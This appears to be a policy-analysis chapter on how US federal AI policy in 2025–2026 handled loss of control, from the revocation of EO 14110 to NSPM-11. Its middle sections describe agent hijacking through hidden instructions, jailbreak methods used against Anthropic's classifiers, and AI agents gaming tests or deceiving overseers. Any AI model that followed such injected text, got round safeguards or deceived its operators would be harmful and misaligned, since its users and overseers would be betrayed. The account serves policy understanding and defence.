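President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is the 59th item, one line long, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148, which cancels 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda. The opening section justifies the revocations by criticising diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and does not mention AI. The order therefore offers almost no evidence of what the new administration thought about loss of control.

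### What the revocation ended

Two provisions that bear on loss of control lapsed with the order: the definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its third criterion, and the instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which was the legal basis for the reporting duty. Executive Order 14148 also has a standard clause preserving any authority that Congress has given an agency. BIS could therefore have kept surveying AI companies after 20 January, but it no longer had orders to do so.

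The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed a permanent reporting rule. A February 2026 copy of the notice still lists the rule as a proposal, so the new administration never had to repeal it formally.

Officials presumably kept what they had learned. Commerce had collected initial survey responses from major developers and cloud companies by the time it proposed the reporting requirement, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

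Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) describes the revocation as dismantling a framework that had required companies to share safety data. That description is fair, but the framework required little information about loss of control beyond the results of any self-replication tests.

### What it left standing

The revocation did not automatically cancel documents that agencies had written under the order.

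| Document or body | What it rested on | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | The order | Lapsed, but other documents still quoted it |
| Instruction to collect reports | The order, using the Defense Production Act | Lapsed; the act remained |
| NIST's 2023 risk framework | A direction from Congress | Stood |
| Generative AI Profile | NIST's voluntary guidance, written under the order | Stood, subject to review |
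| Draft misuse guidelines | NIST's voluntary guidance, written under the order | Stood as a draft |
| AI Safety Institute | NIST | Stood |
| NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum | A separate presidential directive | Probably stood until June 2026 |

NIST's other work on AI did not depend on Biden's order. When NIST reorganised its AI consortium in 2026, it cited the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and two Trump administration documents as the basis for the consortium's work.

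Executive Order 14148 also subjected the surviving documents to review. It directed two senior White House officials to examine everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The National Security Advisor had 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. These reviews did not quickly change NIST's guidance. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported in July 2025 that the White House was still planning to revise Biden-era AI guidelines.

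Cyberattacks were also covered by a separate national emergency, declared in a 2015 order that Executive Order 14110 had amended. In a letter to Congress on 17 March, the White House reported that Executive Order 14110 had been revoked but that the emergency remained in effect. No comparable declaration covered the evasion of human control, so after the revocation that danger appeared only in documents that had adopted the order's definition.

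### Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

The order does not contain the word "risk", and "safe" appears only once, where it cites the title of Biden's order. The only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It uses an existing statute's definition of AI and creates no category of dangerous model, so nothing replaced the third criterion.

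Most of the order concerns procedure. Senior advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to immediately review all agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with the dominance policy or obstructed it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. The order named only two documents for revision, both Office of Management and Budget memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

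The order directed reviewers to look for obstacles to American dominance but did not require them to judge whether any particular danger was real. Guidance on keeping a model under control could have passed such a review because companies did not have to follow it.

Executive Order 14148 made the revocation, as the letter to Congress correctly states, but later accounts sometimes credit Executive Order 14179. In December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the President had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" pursuant to Executive Order 14179. It is also hard to describe the provisions on dangerous models as paralyzing, since they let companies release a model without approval.

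### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His best-known line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he qualified this, saying it didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

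Vance had two main arguments against heavy regulation. He thought it would deter innovators from taking necessary risks, and he suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. The second argument is a good reason to look closely at a company's proposals, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

Vance did discuss national security threats, but all of them came from people. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He also warned countries against cheap foreign technology whose makers would "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure". He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands". The comparison covers misuse but leaves out loss of control, because a sword cannot act on its own.

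Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance, also spoke in Paris and did raise that danger. He said that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which more than 60 countries supported. The declaration called for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", the same adjectives as the title of Biden's order, but it also covered digital divides, sustainability and human rights. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the British government also refused to sign. The US refusal therefore doesn't reveal much about its views on loss of control.

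### Pressure on the institute

The administration did not invite anyone from AISI to Paris, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure shortly before the summit. A week after Vance's speech, news outlets reported a plan to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

The plan targeted probationary staff, usually people in their first year, which included most AISI employees because the institute was new. Axios could not tell whether officials objected to the institute's work or were only cutting the employees who were easiest to fire. Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) later reported that the institute narrowly escaped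 major cuts.

In March, WIRED's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025) described a new agreement for scientists who worked with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and had dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. It instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

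Those last words closely follow the policy section of Executive Order 14179, which is probably their source. Smith (2025) also linked the agreement to the order in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She thought the institute had probably needed to rewrite its plan to survive.

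Only the deletion of "AI safety" matters much for loss of control, and its practical effect was unclear. WIRED reported that the institute's remit under Biden had included finding out whether advanced models could become deceptive. AISI's published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had not measured deception, so the new agreement did not end an established public testing programme. WIRED was unsure whether the wording would change most researchers' work.

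### What Lutnick announced in June

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The decision to drop "safety" from the name may have come late, since Axios had reported five days earlier that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Some members of Congress already wanted to drop the word. In February, Representative Jay Obernolte had said he would reintroduce a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

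Lutnick gave his reasons at a gala in Washington that evening. The Georgetown Dish, a local news site, quotes him as calling AI safety "sort of an opinion-based model". He contrasted this with the Commerce Department, which he called "the standards department" and said had been most successful in cybersecurity. He wanted people to go to the centre voluntarily for analysis and standards, according to *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), an account by the evening's host, Washington AI Network.

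The formal mandate appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It gives CAISI six tasks:

- develop security guidelines and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American and adversary AI systems, and follow the adoption of foreign ones;
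- assess adversaries' systems for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors;
- work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on tests;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Under the second task, CAISI was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the instruction that matters most for loss of control. The table compares the mandate with the order's definition and with the tests that NSM-25 assigned to AISI in October 2024.

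| Danger | Order's definition, 2023 | AISI's tests under NSM-25, 2024 | CAISI's mandate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Not named |
| Evasion of human control | Yes | No | Not named |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour | No | Yes | Not named |
| Automated development of dangerous models | No | Yes | Not named |
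| Backdoors and malign influence in foreign systems | No | No | Yes |

Cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons appear in all three columns. Radiological and nuclear weapons are missing from the new list, probably because Lutnick was describing unclassified evaluations and NSM-25 had already given nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy, which does such work in secret.

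That explanation doesn't work for the evasion of human control, because no other agency was responsible for it. The two abilities related to autonomy also disappeared from the published list. This is a bigger change in practice, because the government had told AISI to test for them. NSM-25 seems to have remained in force, so CAISI's staff could still have cited it as authority for autonomy tests, though Lutnick did not encourage them to.

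### "Demonstrable" and "such as"

The words "such as" allow for other dangers, as "such as by" did in the order's definition. CAISI could have tested whether a model deceives its overseers if officials considered that risk "demonstrable", a word the statement does not define.

Lutnick probably meant that a risk is demonstrable if testers can show the dangerous ability in a model. If he had meant that the risk must already have caused real harm, the condition would probably exclude biological weapons, which are on the list. Some forms of evasion can be shown in a model, as Scheurer and colleagues' stock-trading experiment with GPT-4 had already done, so they would qualify. Permanent loss of control would not, because nobody can demonstrate it in advance.

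The mandate therefore permitted work on loss of control but did not require it. Staff in a small organisation are likely to spend their time on the subjects the Secretary has named, so they were less likely to work on loss of control. The reference to "capabilities" also favoured other work, because loss of control depends on what a model tends to do unprompted as well as on what it can do.

The addition on foreign systems comes closer to the third criterion than anything else in the statement. CAISI was to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", and the order had also referred to "deception or obfuscation". But a backdoor serves the person who planted it. A foreign coding model that wrote insecure software whenever it detected that it was working for an American defence company would be hiding this from its user while doing what its maker wanted. An American model that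 concealed its actions from its own developer would fall outside this task. The same testing methods could still apply, because both cases involve behaviour that a model hides during inspection.

### Continuity or retreat

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to CAISI's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. Carson had previously criticized the administration, describing the reported job cuts in February as "a gift to China". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* similarly reported that the new name would not mean abandoning safety concerns.

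Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School saw a larger change, writing the day after the announcement that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick had promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", then that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". It is unclear which limits Lutnick meant, since AISI's guidelines and testing agreements were voluntary. In July, Carvao described the renaming as a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* likewise connected the new name to the administration's belief that oversight could make the US less competitive.

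Carson was right about the institute's ordinary work, since the new mandate kept its voluntary agreements, tests of cyber and biological abilities, and cooperation with other agencies. But resisting foreign regulation and comparing American AI with its rivals are tasks for an agency that promotes an industry, so Carvao was right about the institute's new purpose. His description of the old institute is too generous on loss of control, because AISI had limited its main guidelines to misuse and NSM-25 had assigned it tests of autonomy but not of deception.

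Industry groups were mostly pleased. CIO Dive quoted the Information Technology Industry Council, which welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and asked the administration to work with Congress on giving CAISI enough resources. The Business Software Alliance looked forward to "learning more about the details". CIO Dive asked the Commerce Department how the new body would differ from the old one, but received no immediate answer.

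## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick announced CAISI's mandate, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which Executive Order 14179 had called for. The plan is mostly about winning a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence" by cutting regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. On extreme risks, it directs agencies to test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to start research on controlling AI systems, but it doesn't list evasion of human control among the dangers to test for.

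In the introduction, three of the President's advisers wrote that the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing AI, and must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". Loss of control could count as an emerging risk, but hardly as an unforeseen one, because an executive order had named it 21 months earlier.

### Cyberattacks, weapons and synthetic DNA

Near the end of the main text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, reproduced by AGORA), the White House said that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for these risks, in partnership with their developers.

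The White House reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models indicate what foreign adversaries will soon have. The same reasoning would apply to evasion of control, since an American model that deceived its developers would suggest that later foreign models might do the same. Uncertainty does not explain the omission either, because the listed dangers are things that models "may" do in future, a looser standard than the "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's June mandate.

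The plan again listed nuclear and radiological weapons, which the mandate had left out, but it did not list the two autonomy-related abilities that NSM-25 had directed AISI to test in 2024. As in the earlier documents, the words "such as" meant CAISI could still add them.

The plan's firmest measures on extreme risk concern biosecurity. Someone who has used AI to design a dangerous pathogen still has to make it, and laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can check whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is who they claim to be. The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research funding to use suppliers that make both checks, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for someone to take a rejected order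 to another company. These checks could work whichever AI model the customer had used, even if the model's safeguards had failed.

Most of the plan's actions on risk name an agency, but almost none has a deadline or a budget.

| Action | Agencies named | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI leads | None | None |
| Assess adversaries' AI systems | CAISI leads | None | None |
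| Require screening of synthetic DNA orders | None | None | A condition on federal research funding |
| Arrange data-sharing between DNA suppliers | White House science office | None | None |
| Research interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA leads, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | None | No sum given |
| Hold a hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Science Foundation | None | None |
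| Add AI to standards for incident response | NIST, including CAISI | None | None |
| Hold meetings on how to evaluate AI | CAISI | At least twice a year | None |

The plan sets no deadline for agencies' work on extreme risks, so an agency could put it off indefinitely. NSM-25 had given agencies between 30 and 180 days for comparable tests.

The plan included an action on incident response, a subject federal agencies returned to in October 2026. The White House wanted response teams to be ready "if systems fail", to minimize disruption to critical services. The action didn't distinguish between an AI system that breaks down and one that keeps running but does something nobody asked for.

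### What the plan means by control

The plan's section on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" begins by acknowledging that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake". The plan concludes that research breakthroughs would help the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security.

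"Control" here could mean that a system does what its users expect, so that an AI tool for military planners gives sound answers under pressure. A tool that mistakes a hospital for an arms depot is unreliable in this sense. "Control" could also mean that people can restrain a system that is working against them, which is closer to how AI safety researchers use the term. A tool that recognises its mistake and hides it from the officer in charge is evading oversight of this kind.

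The plan's wording suggests more concern with reliability than with loss of control. The section doesn't mention deception, human oversight or resistance to being shut down, and it presents unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI more widely. The proposed hackathon would test systems for "use control", among other things, but the White House didn't define that term either. In nuclear weapons work, it refers to preventing unauthorised use, which concerns who operates a system.

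Later documents widened the meaning. In September 2025, the White House sent agencies a memo whose research priorities included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). On 1 June 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, announced the programme that the plan had asked it to lead. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes the programme as a joint effort with the National Science Foundation (NSF), in close collaboration with CAISI. A longer DARPA report (2026) quotes the plan's instruction and draws on a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies.

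NSF gives AI Forge's control research two purposes: finding ways to verify that models behave reliably and within set bounds today, and preparing for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The first matches the plan, but the second, which is much closer to preventing loss of control, wasn't in the plan's text. A later research agenda, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, raises the question of whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as automated capabilities grow. This wording also goes beyond performance, because an agent can do its task reliably and still escape anyone's authority.

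### How agent hijacking works

While DARPA prepared its programme, CAISI concentrated on security, particularly agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an outsider's hidden instructions redirect an agent. For example, an agent asked to summarise an employee's email might follow a line hidden in one message that tells it to send the employee's files to an outside address.

The attack works because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from the text of a document. Most agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains.

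The institute published this research on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office and before either the plan or the name CAISI existed. Its staff used AgentDojo, a test from ETH Zurich that gives agents simulated tasks in office work, travel booking, banking and messaging. The agent encounters an attack while doing a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The staff added more damaging attacker tasks, such as running an untrusted program and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

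In tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting known attacks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. When American and British testers designed new attacks for that model, the success rate rose to 81 per cent. A low attack success rate on a standard test therefore shows little about how well a model would resist someone who had studied it.

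Persistence also helped attackers. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent for a single attempt and 80 per cent when testers could try 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, 25 attempts would almost always be enough:

1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 1

The average stayed at 80 per cent because the agent was much more resistant to some tasks than to others.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

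A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, whereas in loss of control the system acts outside human direction altogether. The federal guidance of October 2026 treats hijacking as instructed action for this reason. Hijacking can still look like loss of control to the agent's owner, who sees the agent doing things that nobody in the company requested.

A hijacking test measures whether an agent obeys the wrong person, so an agent that ignored every hidden command would get a perfect score even if it misbehaved unprompted. Some defences work against both hijacking and unprompted misbehaviour, because an agent that can't open the payroll system can't damage it on an attacker's behalf or on its own initiative.

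### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. With the evaluation, CAISI carried out the plan's instructions to assess adversaries' AI systems and to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions.

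NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. The table gives percentage scores that CAISI republished that December with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

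| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 (GPT-5) |
| CVE-Bench: exploiting known software flaws | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 (Opus 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 (Opus 4) |
| GPQA: advanced science questions | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 (GPT-5) |
| MMLU-Pro: broad knowledge | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 (Opus 4) |
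| OTIS-AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 (GPT-5) |

DeepSeek was furthest behind in hacking and almost level in general knowledge. Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates" was true of the best American models but less true of gpt-oss, the only downloadable American model in the comparison. DeepSeek V3.1, which was also downloadable, beat gpt-oss on four of these six tests.

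The differences in security were larger. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar work.

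The evaluation gave companies good reasons not to let a DeepSeek agent handle their email, but much less information about loss of control. Its main security findings concern what happens when an attacker manipulates a model, and its other tests measure skill, cost, popularity and political bias.

The hijacking result also didn't hold for all Chinese models. In a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI found that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded. This doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is safe from a determined attacker, since tailored attacks had worked much better against Claude.

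### Security work with OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI tested American products more cooperatively. In July 2025, its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the staff found two software flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The staff then bypassed those protections by adding a hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

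CAISI and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's classifiers, which detect and block attempts to jailbreak Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past one version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Other attacks put harmful requests into cipher or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One jailbreak exposed a weakness serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

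Both projects produced improvements, and both were about people attacking or misusing AI. Testers had unusually deep access, including to versions of Claude with no safeguards. Similar access might have let them study whether a model misbehaves unprompted, but neither company describes CAISI doing so.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the Action Plan gave CAISI the job of helping developers protect themselves. The plan did contain that instruction, but CAISI had already been doing this work for about a year under agreements from the Biden administration.

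### The request for information on agents

CAISI came closer to loss of control in January 2026, when it asked the public how to secure AI agents. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on three sources of risk:

1. attacks on a model through the data it learns from or reads, including hijacking;
2. backdoors that somebody has deliberately planted in a model;
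3. harmful behaviour by "uncompromised models", such as those that "pursue misaligned objectives".

The third can occur without an attacker. CAISI's other example of it is specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. CAISI had reported a few weeks earlier that agents sometimes cheated on its evaluations.

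NIST deleted misaligned goals from its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. Eighteen months later, under an administration that disliked the word "safety", a NIST body called CAISI named them as a risk again. But CAISI was interested in such behaviour only where it threatened the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and systems, the three standard concerns of computer security. That would include an agent that copied company secrets to an outside server, but might not include one that misled its operator about its progress.

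CAISI justified the request mainly by arguing that insecure agents would slow AI adoption and so harm American competitiveness. It also warned of possible catastrophic harm to public safety, but through CBRNE weapons "or other analogous threats".

The questions were more useful for addressing loss of control than that justification suggests. CAISI asked how organisations could restrict what an agent can access, monitor it, require human approval for important actions and reverse unwanted ones. It didn't ask how to detect an agent that deceives its operators, or how to respond to one that resists being switched off.

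Apollo Research still raised the larger danger in its reply, warning that agents could pose new threats "potentially leading to loss of control", according to the summary in its *All Governances Papers*. It recommended faster research into scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, and into models that can detect when they are being tested. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, likewise treats agent misbehaviour as a separate problem from hijacking, and attributes it to developers' lack of methods to guarantee reliable behaviour.

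NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says the responses would inform voluntary guidelines, so the request imposed no obligations. Comments closed on 9 March 2026.

### Whether the plan dropped the risk

In March 2025, before the plan was released, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the case to the White House for including loss of control. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that AI systems would "plausibly end up with unintended and/or malign goals", hide them and resist correction. METR wanted formal standards for when and how developers should measure dangerous capabilities, starting with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, followed by capabilities that amplify the risks from AI systems. The plan covers weapons and cyberattacks but includes no similar warning about hidden goals.

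In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) was more positive about what the plan did include. He put frontier model testing first and the passage on interpretability and control second, and thought that all three of the passage's research actions would probably help make frontier AI secure. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was less favourable. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counted interpretability and model behaviour among the plan's "high-stakes gaps". Since the plan has a section on interpretability, the complaint is best read as a call for the government to do more than sponsor research.

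Federal guidance shifted loss of control from a criterion for classifying models to a research topic, rather than dropping it. Under President Biden's order, evasion of human control was one of the criteria for deciding which models were a national concern, but it triggered no test of its own. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, six months before the plan came out. The plan didn't restore the criterion, but it did call for a research programme on control. These changes made little practical difference to a company whose model deceived its overseers.

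Moving from a criterion to a research programme still had drawbacks. Even a vague criterion gives officials a reason to ask whether a particular model is dangerous, while research may eventually give them better ways to find out but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. The plan also described the problem as one of usefulness, so an agency that followed it closely could stop once AI worked well enough for the military, even if people couldn't restrain a system that worked against them.

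Control research wasn't among the administration's main priorities either. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that when Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, testified to Congress in January 2026, he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

AI Forge started slowly, launching in June 2026, more than ten months after the plan. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-finding site, puts its awards at $750,000 to $3 million per project. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the months after the launch, lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

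## The 2026 orders and the definition of a control incident

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that singles out AI models based on how well they can hack. Three days later, he signed a memorandum that requires military and intelligence agencies to use AI systems that people can steer and control. The White House reached an agreement with six companies in September. In October, three agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. Federal wording on control became much more precise over those months but placed few duties on the companies that build the most capable models.

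### Executive Order 14409 and covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409 created the category of "covered frontier model". Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials use a classified benchmarking process to assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model qualifies. The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

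The order has some resemblance to Executive Order 14110, which also picked out a class of powerful models for official attention.

| Feature | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Dangers that count | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, as examples | Cyber capabilities only |
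| How officials find the models | Computing power used in training | Classified tests |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA |
| What developers do | Report on training, security and red-team results | Give the government early access, if they choose |

Whether a model qualifies under the 2026 order depends on how well it can hack, regardless of whether it deceives its overseers or obeys every instruction.

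The two dangers overlap because an agent usually needs some hacking skill to escape a well-built test environment. The NSA's tests may therefore identify the models most able to escape, but they were not designed to find out whether a model would try.

The order mentions AI agents only once, in a section on crime that directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. That instruction fits poorly with the incidents several companies reported that summer, in which their agents broke into someone else's computers without being asked to.

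Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers, and they finished it that month. The order sets out its public outline. A developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government to choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

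The benchmarking is classified, so outsiders cannot check how the NSA measures a model's hacking ability.

The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. But the government could intervene in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for Congress in July, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The worry was again about what the model could do to computer systems.

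The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security.

The 30-day review would also come too late to prevent some losses of control. It takes place just before a developer shares a finished model with partners, but an agent can escape while the developer is still training or testing it.

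### "Steerable, and controllable"

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced President Biden's NSM-25 on 5 June, deals with control more directly. The White House told the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The 2025 Action Plan had called for research on control without defining the word. NSPM-11 defines all four terms:

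- **Reliability** is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is keeping up that performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not built for.
- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed".

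Controllability, so defined, is close to the opposite of loss of control, while steerability is closer to alignment. Suppose analysts use an AI system to search satellite images for missile launchers. If it keeps flagging every lorry despite their instructions, it is hard to steer. If it also keeps sending alerts to field commanders after the analysts try to stop it, they can't control it either.

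The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the standard "precise" and takes the last term to mean that a system must be "controllable when it drifts". It also points out that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary tests, whereas NSPM-11 moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract.

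The memorandum has some force over companies because agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with those that have repeatedly acted against its policies, which include controllability. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a commercial reason to show that people can correct its models. The requirement covers only the systems that national security agencies adopt, so it doesn't cover the developer's own test environments.

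The White House also worried about losing control of AI systems to outsiders. It told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could switch off a targeting system during a battle. But the rule also makes it harder for a developer to step in when a model misbehaves, even though the developer may be the first to notice. Government staff would have to be able to spot and correct the problem themselves.

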